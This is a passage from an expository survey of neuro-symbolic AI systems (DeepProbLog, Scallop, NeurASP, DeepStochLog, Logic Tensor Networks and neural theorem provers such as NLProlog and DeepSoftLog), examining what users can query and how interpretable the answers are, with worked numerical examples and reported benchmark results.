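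A variant of the test shows that people can sometimes read off what a program has learned. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a fraction of the training labels with random sums and added a probabilistic fact, `noisy`, whose probability the program had to learn. The new rules treat each label as either a random number from 0 to 18 or the true sum of the digits. When 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels were random, the program learned probabilities of 0.212, 0.415, 0.618 and 0.803 for `noisy`. With 80% random labels, it predicted 73.2% of sums correctly, compared with 46.4% for the original program and 8.8% for the convolutional network.

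The learned fraction is a single number whose meaning is fixed by the rules, and anyone who knows the true fraction can check it. It also helps estimate whether a particular label is wrong. Suppose the learned fraction is 0.2 and the network's digit predictions give a labelled sum a probability of 0.001. A random label would produce that sum with probability 0.2 / 19, or about 0.0105, and a correct one with probability 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, so the probability that the label is random is about 0.93.

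### What people can inspect

Users can read the program, follow the circuit for any query, and see every probability that passes from the network to the program. They can also read learned probabilities such as the one for `noisy`. The circuit gives limited information about learning, because it shows the rule for addition, which a person wrote, and is the same for all pairs of images with the same sum. Only the probabilities fed into it come from the network.

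The network's weights and its reasons for an output remain opaque, as with the `red_light` output in the self-driving car. A user can learn that the system answered 1 because it classified the images as a 0 and a 1, but not why it classified `img_a` as a 0. The program treats `digit(img_a, 0)` as a fact with a probability attached, and no rule derives it.

A user can check a network's behavior completely if it has few possible inputs. In another test, Manhaeve and colleagues gave a program the usual procedure for adding long numbers column by column, but let networks learn what to write down and what to carry. After training on two-digit numbers, the program solved every test problem, including those with 64-digit numbers. The networks receive two digits and the previous carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs. A user can query all 200 and know exactly what the networks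 do, even without understanding their weights. There are too many possible images to list, so a user can only test a network that reads images on samples.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) implemented four tasks in several systems and found that DeepProbLog, unlike ProbLog2, does not support several simultaneous queries. So in a task with two logical conditions, they had to train on both joined by "and" and could not use a separate label for each. Programmers must also write their own code to turn raw data into queries.

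### Scallop, NeurASP and DeepStochLog

Three related languages also put classifiers inside logical rules, but their users ask for different things.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) builds on Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog from database research. A user names the output relations of interest, and the system derives the facts in them, each with a probability or a substitute that is faster to compute. Rules can include negation and counting, so a user can ask how many of eight images show a 3. Scallop saves time mainly by keeping only the k most probable proofs of each fact. With k = 1, it would omit the reading "1 then 0" and give a sum of 1 for the two example images a probability of 0.48, rather than the full 0.50 it would give with k = 2. Another setting uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", which yields 0.6, a score that Li and colleagues do not regard as a true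 probability. To interpret a number from Scallop, a user therefore has to know which setting produced it.

Li and colleagues also manually checked the facts that the networks passed to the program, and traced most errors to the networks. In a task about family relationships in short texts, for example, the language model extracted only 84.69% of the stated relationships correctly. This is an advantage over an end-to-end network, where they could have seen only that the final answer was wrong, but the person checking must know the correct relationships.

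*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) uses answer set programming, in which a solver looks for complete sets of facts, called stable models, that satisfy all the rules. The program for adding two digits has 100 stable models, one for each pair of digits. A user states constraints and asks for the probability that they hold. The constraint that the sum is 1 holds in two stable models, "0 then 1" and "1 then 0", whose probabilities again add up to 0.50.

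This form suits questions about which facts are consistent with each other. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 15 images of Sudoku boards, and it then read 15% of new boards without a mistake. The share rose to 49% when the program also required the digits to obey the rules of Sudoku, and to 71% when it required the puzzle to have a solution. NeurASP also allows default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. In one example, the default rule is that cars are larger than people, and the program infers that a car is a toy if it looks smaller than a person even though it is nearer to the camera.

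*DeepStochLog* (Winters, Marra and colleagues, 2021) replaces possible worlds with derivations. Its programs are grammars whose rules have probabilities, some of which come from networks. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses. A derivation applies one rule at each step, so different derivations are mutually exclusive and their probabilities can be added, which makes DeepStochLog much faster. A user can ask for the total probability of a result or for the most probable derivation, such as the most likely way to pair up a row of handwritten brackets. The probability of failed derivations is not reassigned to successful ones, so the probabilities of all results may add up to less than 1.

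| Language | What a user can ask | Result for the two example images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | the probability of a query, with or without evidence | 0.50 for the sum; 0.96 for "0 then 1" given the sum |
| Scallop | the facts in chosen relations, with probabilities or scores | 0.48, 0.50 or 0.6 for the sum, depending on the setting |
| NeurASP | the probability that constraints hold | 0.50 for the sum |
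| DeepStochLog | the probability of a result, or its most probable derivation | 0.50 for the sum; "0 then 1", with 0.48, as the best derivation |

The choice of language has little effect on accuracy in adding single digits. Winters and colleagues measured 97.3% for NeurASP, 97.2% for DeepProbLog and 97.9% for DeepStochLog. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes a later framework in which the programmer selects the type of logic, so one system can reproduce many of these designs.

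None of the four languages can produce an unknown image if its neural component is an ordinary classifier. Winters and colleagues note that a DeepStochLog grammar could generate images if its networks learned the joint distribution of images and labels, but they did not pursue this.

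## What can be asked of a Logic Tensor Network, and what do its truth values mean?

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, whereas DeepProbLog keeps ordinary true-or-false logic and attaches probabilities to its facts. A user can ask an LTN how true any sentence in its vocabulary is, including general rules such as "no crab is both blue and orange". The answer also depends on settings that do not appear in the sentence, which makes it harder to interpret.

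### Real Logic

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, Serafini and colleagues, 2021) defines Real Logic, the logic behind the system. In the animal program, `elephant` is only a name, but in Real Logic every symbol also has a grounding, which maps it to numbers or to a function on numbers. The numbers are arranged in tensors, which are arrays of any shape, such as a list or a grid.

| Symbol | Grounding | Example |
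|---|---|---|
| constant | a tensor | the pixel values of one image |
| variable | a list of tensors | all the images in a data set |
| function | a function from tensors to tensors | a network that predicts a house price from six features |
| predicate | a function from tensors to a number between 0 and 1 | a network that judges whether an image shows a 3 |

Words such as "and" become fuzzy operators, formulas that compute the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of its parts. For parts with truth values a and b, LTN normally uses these:

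- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
- a or b = a + b − ab
- a implies b = 1 − a + ab

When a and b are 0 or 1, the results agree with ordinary logic. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) illustrates intermediate values with an image of two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". The rule's condition then has truth value 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and its conclusion has truth value 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. For this pair of objects, the whole rule has truth value 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55, or about 0.62.

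### Learning as satisfying a knowledge base

An LTN knowledge base is a set of sentences together with groundings, some of which have adjustable parameters. The training labels are sentences too. For a classifier of crabs, Badreddine and colleagues state that every crab in a list of blue crabs is blue, and add the rule that no crab is both blue and orange. Learning is a search for the parameters that make all the sentences as true as possible together:

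θ* = the θ that maximises Sat(K, θ)

Here K is the set of sentences, θ the parameters, and Sat a function that combines the sentences' truth values into one number. The loss is 1 − Sat.

The derivatives show how a rule corrects the network. In the chair example, a small rise in the truth value of "object 2 is a cushion" raises the rule's truth value by 0.77 times that amount, while the same rise for "object 2 is an armrest" raises it by 0.43 times. Training therefore pushes the network mainly towards "cushion", already the more likely of the two. Van Krieken and colleagues say such derivatives have "a somewhat explainable meaning".

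The task of adding two handwritten digits can be stated in one sentence: for every training pair, there exist two digits with the labelled sum such that the first image shows the first digit and the second image shows the second. LTN predicted 98.04% of sums correctly after training on 30,000 pairs and 93.49% after training on 3,000. The published figures for DeepProbLog are about one percentage point lower, but the LTN figures are averages that leave out the five worst of 15 runs, and about one run in five got stuck at the start of training.

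DeepProbLog uses its rules to compute every answer, whereas LTN uses them to train the network. To classify a crab after training, LTN only runs the network. A user who adds a rule to a trained LTN can immediately ask how true it is, but the classifications stay the same until the user retrains the network.

### How strict is "for all"?

A general rule has one truth value for each item in the data, and LTN has to reduce these to a single number. For n values a₁ to aₙ, it computes

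for all = 1 − ((1/n) × Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

Each error, 1 − aᵢ, is the distance of aᵢ from full truth, so the result is 1 minus a generalised mean of the errors. The designer chooses p, which must be at least 1.

Suppose the truth values are 1, 1 and 0.4, so the errors are 0, 0 and 0.6. With p = 1, the mean error is 0.2 and the rule's truth value is 0.80. With p = 2, the mean squared error is 0.36 / 3 = 0.12, whose square root is about 0.35, so the rule's truth value is about 0.65. As p grows, the largest error has more influence and the rule's truth value approaches 0.4, the lowest of the three values. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a rule that holds perfectly for 99 items and fails completely for one.

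| p | Values 1, 1 and 0.4 | 99 values of 1 and one of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| towards infinity | 0.40 | 0 |

The same sentence about the same data therefore means different things under different values of p. Badreddine and colleagues explain that "for all" with a low p in effect means "for some", and with a higher p "for most". They usually train with p = 2 but ask questions with p = 5, because a high p makes the network concentrate on outliers during training and generalise poorly, while a person asking a question wants to know about exceptions. In one knowledge base they set p to 6 for two rules about friendship and to 2 for the others. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses the same formula and also describes p as controlling strictness. The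 sentences themselves don't show p, so a reported truth value means little unless p is reported with it.

### Four kinds of query

Badreddine and colleagues distinguish four types of query.

| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| truth query | Is every blue crab male? | a degree of truth |
| value query | What is the grounding of this person? | a tensor |
| truth query on unseen data | Which of these new crabs are blue? | a degree of truth for each crab |
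| value query on unseen data | What are these new houses worth? | a predicted price for each house |

Truth queries let a person test a guess about what the network has learned. Badreddine and colleagues queried the crab classifier with three sentences during training. "Every blue crab is also orange" and "every blue crab is male" became less true, and "no blue crab is orange" became more true. The last result adds little, since for each crab this sentence has the same truth value, 1 − ab, as the training rule against being both blue and orange. The query about males is more informative because no training sentence linked colour to sex. LTN's contribution is a common language for the questions, since a programmer could compute the same numbers from the outputs of any crab classifier.

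If a truth query leaves a variable open, LTN returns a truth value for every item on the variable's list. A user can therefore ask which stored images show a 4, but cannot ask for a new image of a 4. A designer can add an image generator as a function, but the generator would be another network that runs in only one direction.

The answer to a value query is readable only if its numbers have a known meaning, as a predicted house price does. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the network has learned to represent things, have no such meaning. In an example about smoking and cancer, LTN learned an embedding of five numbers for each of 14 people. Badreddine and colleagues had to project the embeddings onto a plane to interpret them, and a straight line there seemed to separate smokers from non-smokers. Researchers analyse the hidden layers of end-to-end networks in much the same way.

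Queries on unseen data show whether the network's behaviour generalises. A rule can be almost fully true of the training crabs and much less true of other crabs.

### Does a statement follow from the knowledge base?

A high truth value does not prove that a statement follows from the knowledge base. De Smet and De Raedt point out that many fuzzy systems evaluate a sentence under a single interpretation, which for LTN means one trained set of parameters. Badreddine and colleagues define consequence more strictly, using a threshold q between 0.5 and 1. A statement follows if its truth value is at least q under every set of parameters that satisfies the knowledge base to at least q. Because nobody can check infinitely many sets of parameters, Badreddine and colleagues propose two approximations.

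A user can test whether a statement follows from a Logic Tensor Network's knowledge base in two ways. The first is to query after learning, also called brave inference. The user trains the system several times from random starting points and checks whether the statement comes out true each time. The second is reasoning by refutation, in which the system searches for a counterexample. It looks for parameters that make the statement as false as possible, with a penalty if the satisfaction of the knowledge base falls below the threshold q.

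Badreddine and colleagues used brave inference and the search for a counterexample to test whether A follows from "A or B", with q = 0.95. It does not, because B alone might be true. The truth values a and b are adjustable and start at 0, and the knowledge base has truth a + b − ab. The derivative is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b, so training raises both values equally until they reach 1. All ten runs ended there, and brave inference wrongly concluded that A follows. The search for a counterexample ended at a = 0 and b = 1, which refutes the claim.

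Unequal starting values would have exposed the mistake. If a starts at 0.2 and b at 0.7, small gradient steps bring b to 1 when a has only reached about 0.26, and the gradient for a is then zero. Repeated training is therefore a useful test only if the runs can end at different values.

The smoking example shows a similar problem. Over ten runs, the sentence "everyone with cancer smokes" approached full truth. But the knowledge base contains only the reverse rule, that smokers get cancer, and does not state whether six of the 14 people have cancer. A non-smoker with cancer among those six would break none of the rules. At p = 5, one such person would lower the truth of the sentence to 0.41, even if it held perfectly for everyone else. The network had generalised from the other eight people, among whom both cancer patients smoke, which is a reasonable guess but does not follow logically from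 the knowledge base.

A counterexample settles the question, because anyone can insert the numbers and check them. If a search finds none, the question remains open, because gradient methods follow the local slope and can stop where no small step helps, even though a counterexample exists elsewhere. Van Krieken and colleagues tested gradient ascent on the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". It found a best solution from only 88.8% of random starting points, although the formula has just three adjustable numbers.

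LTN's refutation procedure can even count a failed search as a proof. If the best parameters it finds leave the knowledge base's satisfaction level below q, the procedure treats the knowledge base as unsatisfiable, so every statement follows from it. It gives the same result when satisfying parameters exist but the search misses them. By contrast, Prolog's answer about the elephant and the monkey rests on a chain of rules that a person can check.

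### Truth degrees are not probabilities

*ULLER* (2024) describes how fuzzy systems treat a digit classifier's output probabilities as degrees of truth. Sometimes this doesn't change the result. For the self-driving car, the fuzzy "or" gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as the probability of having to stop, because the probability calculation assumed that the concepts were independent.

Fuzzy truth values differ from probabilities when concepts depend on each other. Suppose a classifier gives a smudged digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 3 and 0.5 of being an 8. The probability that it is one or the other is 1, but the fuzzy "or" gives 0.75. The fuzzy value of "it is a 3 or it is not a 3" is also 0.75, and that of "it is a 3 and it is a 3" is 0.25. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes such differences to the fact that a probability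 is a sum over possible worlds, while a fuzzy truth value depends on how the formula is written. Repeating a statement can therefore change its fuzzy truth value but not its probability.

The two example images from the addition task make the problem concrete. DeepProbLog gave their sum a probability of 0.50 of being 1. LTN computes "there exist two digits" as another generalised mean:

there exists = ((1/n) × Σᵢ aᵢ^p)^(1/p)

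The readings "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" have truth 0.48 and 0.02, so the result is 0.25 at p = 1, 0.34 at p = 2 and 0.43 at p = 6. The result also depends on the number of possible readings. If the network gives the reading "4 then 5" a truth of 1, the statement that the digits add up to 9 has truth 0.1 at p = 1 and 0.68 at p = 6, because the nine other pairs with that sum have truth 0. Badreddine and colleagues found p = 1 adequate for training on longer numbers, but concede that the resulting truth value is not meaningful for reasoning.

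Fuzzy logic was designed for vague statements such as "this person is tall", which can be true to a degree. Degrees of truth do not suit digit classification, since an image of a 3 is not partly an 8. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* makes the same distinction and presents probability as the more natural match for machine learning.

The reply about computation is better. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) notes that the number of possible worlds explodes as problems grow, which makes fuzzy logic easier to compute. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) acknowledges this argument but objects that complex formulas become hard to interpret. The truth values are still useful for comparisons under fixed settings, such as whether a rule became more or less true during training, but they should not be read as chances of being right.

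### Rules that the network may break

Marconato and colleagues explain that LTN penalises violations of the knowledge base during training but does not forbid them. The smoking example needs this tolerance because its knowledge base includes the rule that smokers get cancer but lists two smokers who do not have it. These sentences cannot all be true in ordinary logic. The result with LTN was a compromise that slightly changed the facts about two people and partly violated a rule that smoking spreads between friends.

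Badreddine and colleagues consider such tolerance necessary for real-world knowledge. The rule that every cat has a tail, for instance, should remain usable despite tailless Manx cats. But this tolerance limits control, because writing down a fact or a rule does not guarantee that the network will follow it. A truth query can reveal that a rule has failed on particular data, but only a hard constraint can prevent the failure. In a classifier of iris flowers, for example, Badreddine and colleagues omitted the rule that each flower belongs to only one species, because the output layer already forces the three species' values to add up to 1.

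### Fuzzy operators and their gradients

The choice of operators also affects what the network learns. For example, if the rule is that all ravens are black and the network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, training can raise the truth value of "black" or lower that of "raven". The formula for "implies" determines how strongly it does each. Van Krieken and colleagues compared several such formulas. In the table, a is the truth value of "raven" and c is the truth value of "black".

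| Implication | Truth of the rule | Push to raise "black" | Push to lower "raven" | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach, used by LTN | 1 − a + ac | a | 1 − c | 96.3% |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0 | 90.5% |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1/a if a > c, otherwise 0 | c/a² if a > c, otherwise 0 | 93.6% |
| no rules | – | – | – | 95.2% |

Consider the rule that ravens are black, applied to an object for which "raven" has truth 0.1 and "black" has truth 0. The object is probably neither a raven nor black. The Gödel implication pushes "black" up with strength 1, and the Goguen implication does so with strength 10. The Reichenbach implication is more sensible, because it pushes "black" up with strength only 0.1 and pushes "raven" down with strength 1.

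The accuracies come from a test in which only 1% of the handwritten digits had labels. The network learned from the rest through rules such as "if x is a 0 and y is the same digit as x, then y is a 0". With the Gödel and Goguen implications, adding correct rules made the network less accurate than training it on the labels alone. Only 5% of the Gödel implication's gradient on conclusions went in the right direction, compared with 73% for the Reichenbach implication. However, 91% of the Reichenbach implication's total gradient went to the conditions, so the network satisfied the rules largely by making their conditions false.

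Van Krieken and colleagues obtained their best results by mixing operators from different families, but these mixtures no longer obey the usual logical laws. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore train the network differently, which makes a rule's effect harder for an expert to predict. Badreddine and colleagues responded by taking "and", "or" and "implies" from the product family, the only one that had worked well throughout. They adjusted these operators slightly near 0 and 1, where gradients can vanish or explode.

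Even these operators can distort a network's confidence. If A and B have truth values a and b, the rule "not both A and B" has truth 1 − ab, which reaches 1 only if a or b is 0. Training therefore pushes one of them towards 0, even if the data contain no evidence about which is false. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) describes this bias towards certainty for the product and Gödel operators. The Łukasiewicz "or", the smaller of 1 and a + b, avoids this bias but often gives the network no gradient to learn from.

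### What recent studies measure

In *sLTN*, Rinaldi and Serafini (2026) extend the language to time steps, sequences and graphs. A user can write, for example, that a digit complete in one frame of a video stays complete in the next. They also note that logical rules in recommendation systems provide a way to explain the recommendations. This remark describes a possible benefit without measuring whether the explanations help anyone.

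*Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (2026) adds rules to an image generator and evaluates the result by rule satisfaction, training losses, the accuracy of the network that tells real images from generated ones, and visual inspection. Rule satisfaction is a truth query that measures how well the outputs agree with the rules under the chosen operators. It is the closest of these measures to a test of interpretability, but such a test would have to check whether people who read the rules and truth values can predict what the network does next.

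## Do neural theorem provers show how they reached an answer?

A neural theorem prover answers a query with a proof, which a Logic Tensor Network cannot do. The proof lists the rules and facts behind the answer, and a person can read it much like a proof in Prolog. However, a step in the proof may match symbols that are only similar, and the prover learns these similarities from data. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced the design to fill gaps in knowledge bases, which are collections of facts about named things.

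### Matching by closeness

Ordinary unification requires identical symbols, so a Prolog rule about `grandfatherOf` is useless for a query about `grandpaOf`. Rocktäschel and Riedel gave every predicate and every constant a learned vector, like the embeddings in a Logic Tensor Network. With their settings, the match between two symbols a and b scores

match(a, b) = exp(−distance(a, b))

In this kind of matching, called soft unification, identical symbols score 1, symbols 0.2 apart score about 0.82, and symbols 0.5 apart score about 0.61. Variables work as they do in Prolog and do not lower the score.

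### From a query to a proof

The prover uses Prolog's backward chaining, which starts at the query and works back to the facts. The search builds a neural network out of three modules:

- The unify module compares two statements symbol by symbol and records the values of variables.
- The OR module tries a query against every fact and the left-hand side of every rule, because any one of them may prove it.
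- The AND module takes the conditions of a rule in turn and sends each to the OR module, because all of them must hold.

Suppose the knowledge base contains one rule and two facts:

```
grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y).
dadOf(abe, homer).
parentOf(homer, bart).
```

The query is `grandpaOf(abe, bart)`. It would fail in Prolog because `grandpaOf` does not appear in the program. In the neural prover, the OR module applies the rule, and the unify module compares `grandpaOf` with `grandfatherOf`. If their distance is 0.2, the match scores 0.82. X becomes `abe` and Y becomes `bart`.

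The AND module must then prove `fatherOf(abe, Z)`. The closest fact is `dadOf(abe, homer)`, which sets Z to `homer`. If the two predicates are 0.5 apart, this match scores 0.61. The remaining condition, `parentOf(homer, bart)`, is a stated fact and scores 1.

A proof's score is the score of its weakest match, here 0.61, and the query gets the score of its best proof. Another proof matches the query directly with `parentOf(homer, bart)`, treating `grandpaOf` as `parentOf` and Abe as Homer. If those distances are 1.2 and 0.7, the matches score 0.30 and 0.50, so this proof scores 0.30 and the query's score remains 0.61. That score is a degree of truth rather than a probability, so Marra and colleagues classify the prover as fuzzy.

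To train the prover, Rocktäschel and Riedel hid one known fact at a time and raised the score of its best proof from the remaining facts and rules. They also swapped entities in known facts to create statements that were probably false, and lowered their scores.

### Either argument can be unknown

The same proof answers the query `grandpaOf(Q, bart)` (who is Bart's grandfather?) by setting Q to `abe`. The query `grandpaOf(abe, Q)` returns `bart`. A neural theorem prover is therefore declarative about relations it has partly learned, unlike an ordinary classifier inside DeepProbLog.

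Rocktäschel and Riedel tested something close to this on three of their knowledge bases. They ranked each test fact against all versions of it with a different first or second argument, which amounts to asking the system to fill in each argument in turn.

The prover can answer only with entities listed in the knowledge base, not with new images. Its answers are also less definite than Prolog's. Two different symbols always match to some degree, so a proof fails only if the numbers of arguments differ, the same rule comes up twice or the search reaches its depth limit. A query with an unknown argument therefore returns a ranking of answers, and the user has to decide where to cut it off.

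### Learning rules from templates

People can write rules for the prover by hand, or they can supply templates such as

```
r(X, Y) :- s(X, Z), t(Z, Y).
```

The template fixes the shape of a rule but not its three predicates, r, s and t. Each predicate starts as a random vector, which training adjusts along with all the other vectors. For most of their knowledge bases, Rocktäschel and Riedel used three templates with 20 copies of each.

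To read a learned rule, a program decodes it by replacing each of its vectors with the nearest known predicate. The weakest of these matches is the rule's confidence. These are some of the rules they found:

| Confidence | Decoded rule | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | `locatedIn(X,Y) :- locatedIn(X,Z), locatedIn(Z,Y)` | countries |
| 0.63 | `locatedIn(X,Y) :- neighborOf(X,Z), locatedIn(Z,Y)` | countries |
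| 0.32 | `locatedIn(X,Y) :- neighborOf(X,Z), neighborOf(Z,W), locatedIn(W,Y)` | countries |
| 0.88 | `interacts_with(X,Y) :- interacts_with(X,Z), interacts_with(Z,Y)` | medicine |
| 0.98 | `term15(X,Y) :- term5(Y,X)` | kinship |

A rule's confidence measures how well its words fit the vectors, but a reader may easily mistake it for the share of cases in which the rule holds. The second rule places a country in the same region as its neighbour, which Rocktäschel and Riedel note is not always correct. The third rule's confidence of 0.32 means that at least one vector lies 1.14 away from the predicate that stands for it, more than five times the distance between `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf` in the example above.

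The prover computes with the vectors, not the decoded words. Suppose a learned condition is at distance 0.5 from `fatherOf` and 0.6 from `motherOf`. Decoding turns it into `fatherOf`, but the condition matches facts about fathers with a score of 0.61 and facts about mothers with a score of 0.55. Someone who saw just the decoded rule would expect it to match only facts about fathers.

To understand a rule, a reader also has to know what its words mean. The kinship rule has the highest confidence in the table, but the data set replaces relation names with codes, so the reader learns only that one unknown relation is the reverse of another.

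### Accuracy compared with ComplEx

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared their prover with ComplEx, then a leading method for predicting missing facts. ComplEx computes a score directly from the vectors of a fact's predicate and two entities, and gives no proof. They also trained a combined version, in which ComplEx helped train the vectors but only the prover answered queries. They reported that their system beat ComplEx on three of four knowledge bases.

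On the first dataset, which covers the locations of 244 countries, the combined version did significantly better in all three tasks. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for the other three datasets, which is 1 if the correct fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Knowledge base | ComplEx | Prover alone | Combined version | Prover alone, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
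| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| UMLS (medicine) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

By this measure the combined version is ahead only on UMLS. But it ranks the correct fact first more often on Kinship (76% against 70%) and in the top three more often on Nations (89% against 84%).

The last column comes from *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019), in which Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues found that a faulty evaluation function had inflated the original results. They did not recalculate ComplEx on these three datasets, so the original claim of three wins is doubtful.

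Their own version, the Greedy NTP, is better evidence that a system can provide proofs without losing accuracy. It considers only the facts and rules closest to each query, which makes it fast enough for much larger knowledge bases. On WN18, a set of facts about English word meanings, it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.942, the same as ComplEx.

### Reading the winning proof

Minervini and colleagues printed the best proofs for several facts in WN18. Two of them support the statement that the Congo is part of Africa:

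| Score | Rule | Fact used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | `part_of(X,Y) :- has_part(Y,X)` | Africa has the Congo as a part |
| 0.787 | `part_of(X,Y) :- instance_hyponym(Y,X)` | the Congo is an instance of "African country" |

The first is a proper argument. The second depends on a false rule, that an instance of something is part of it, and on treating "African country" as "Africa". Minervini and colleagues present the second as a non-trivial explanation based on similarity. It gives a sensible reason for the answer, but a reader has to notice the two loose steps and accept them anyway.

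The printed proof faithfully shows which comparison limited the query's score. The prover scores each proof by its weakest match and returns the highest of these scores, so the losing proofs add nothing to the result. But the proof does not show why two vectors are close. Their distance depends on everything the prover learned in training and is as opaque as a classifier's output for `digit(img_a, 0)`.

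The winning proof may also score only slightly higher than a very different one. Rocktäschel and Riedel calculate that a rule with two conditions produces a million proofs to compare when the knowledge base has 1,000 facts. In the family example, training could bring `grandpaOf` to within 0.4 of `parentOf`, and Abe to within 0.3 of Homer. The rival proof would then score 0.67 and win. The answer would still be correct, but the stated reason would be that Homer is Bart's parent and Abe resembles Homer.

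*NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) reports this kind of reasoning in practice. The system applies soft unification to text by treating a sentence that mentions two entities as a predicate that links them, so "is located in" can match "lies in" without anyone translating the sentences into logic. In one proof, it derived that a concert hall is in Russia by making the hall's vector similar to Saint Petersburg's, without a rule connecting the two places.

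To find out how common this was, Weber and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured its accuracy again on development data:

| Question type | Full system | Without rules | Without training the entity vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug interactions | 65.8% | 64.3% | 37.1% |
| publisher | 83.3% | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| developer | 69.0% | 69.0% | 41.4% |
| country | 77.8% | 74.2% | 72.2% |
| record label | 79.5% | 74.9% | 64.7% |

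The rules made little or no difference, but the entity vectors mattered a great deal. Weber and colleagues infer that much of the reasoning happens in the vectors and describe the system as only partially interpretable.

Like the extracted facts in Scallop, the proofs were still useful for tracing errors. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and a purely neural system got right. In 49%, NLProlog had matched the wrong entities, for instance by choosing a record label because it came from the artist's country. In 22%, it had found the correct entities in a sentence that did not express the relevant relation. In another 25%, its answer was correct, but the data set listed a different one.

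### Correct predictions without the correct rules

Even if a prover predicts facts well, its decoded rules may not be the true ones. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, tested this with artificial data. They planted a known rule among five predicates, gave the prover the right template and checked whether any learned rule decoded to the planted one. This check isn't possible on most real knowledge bases because their true rules are unknown.

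In the table, the prediction score is the probability that a true fact outranks a false one, so 0.5 would be guessing.

| Conditions in the planted rule | Rules recovered | Prediction score | Rules recovered after the fix | Prediction score after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.81 | 92% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.81 | 64% | 0.96 |

The original prover almost never found a rule with two or three conditions, although its predictions were far better than chance. De Jong and Sha attribute this to how each training step adjusts only the weakest match of the best proof. Suppose the planted rule is that anyone with a brother has a sibling. The prover can learn this rule, or it can move `HasBrother` and `HasSibling` together and match them directly. Whichever proof starts with the higher score improves further, and training never improves the other.

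The shortcut is also logically flawed. Distance is the same in both directions, so a prover that infers "sibling" from "brother" because the two are close will infer "brother" from "sibling" with equal confidence, even though only the first inference is valid.

The fix was to train several proofs at once, including the best ones that use a rule and the best that do not. This raised recovery of two-condition rules from 4% to 92%, but recovery fell to 47% when the data contained two planted rules instead of one.

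### DeepSoftLog

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, traced such problems to the use of the minimum and maximum. One fault is that two programs with the same logical meaning can give different scores. Suppose a program lists the colours white, grey and black and has the rule

```
same(X, X) :- colour(X).
```

A second program replaces the rule with three facts, `same(white, white)`, `same(grey, grey)` and `same(black, black)`. Suppose grey lies halfway between white and black, at a distance of 0.5 from each. The first program gives the query `same(white, black)` a score of exp(−1), or 0.37. The second can match the query with `same(grey, grey)`. White and black each match grey with a score of exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and the minimum of the two is also 0.61, so the second program scores white and black as more alike than the first does.

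Multiplying the matches removes this advantage, because 0.61 × 0.61 is again 0.37. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the product of its matches is never higher than the direct match's score. Multiplication also lowers the score with each additional loose match. Five matches of 0.61 in a row score 0.61 under the minimum but 0.08 as a product.

Maene and De Raedt built this into DeepSoftLog, an extension of ProbLog. The programmer marks with `~` the terms that may match softly, and all others must match exactly. The meaning of a marked fact such as `0.2::event(~earthquake)` is given by an ordinary probabilistic program:

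```
0.2::event(~V) :- ~V ≃ ~earthquake.
0.5::~landslide ≃ ~earthquake.
```

In the second line, a landslide matches an earthquake with probability 0.5, which gives `event(~landslide)` a probability of 0.1. This makes soft matches easier to inspect, because each has its own line and the programmer decides where they may occur, but the 0.5 still comes from learned vectors.

On the hardest task about countries, DeepSoftLog scored 97.9 out of 100, compared with 87.7 for the Greedy NTP and 56.7 for the original prover. On the task of middle difficulty, DeepSoftLog's score fell from 97.7 to 23.7 when Maene and De Raedt restored the minimum and maximum. These scores measure predictions, so they do not show that the decoded rules are the true ones.

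The repair also makes answers harder to trace, because DeepSoftLog combines all the proofs of a query into one probability, and the best proof no longer accounts for the whole number. Calculating that probability exactly often takes too much computation, and Maene and De Raedt warn that keeping only the best few proofs brings back the original training problem.

### Provers in 2026

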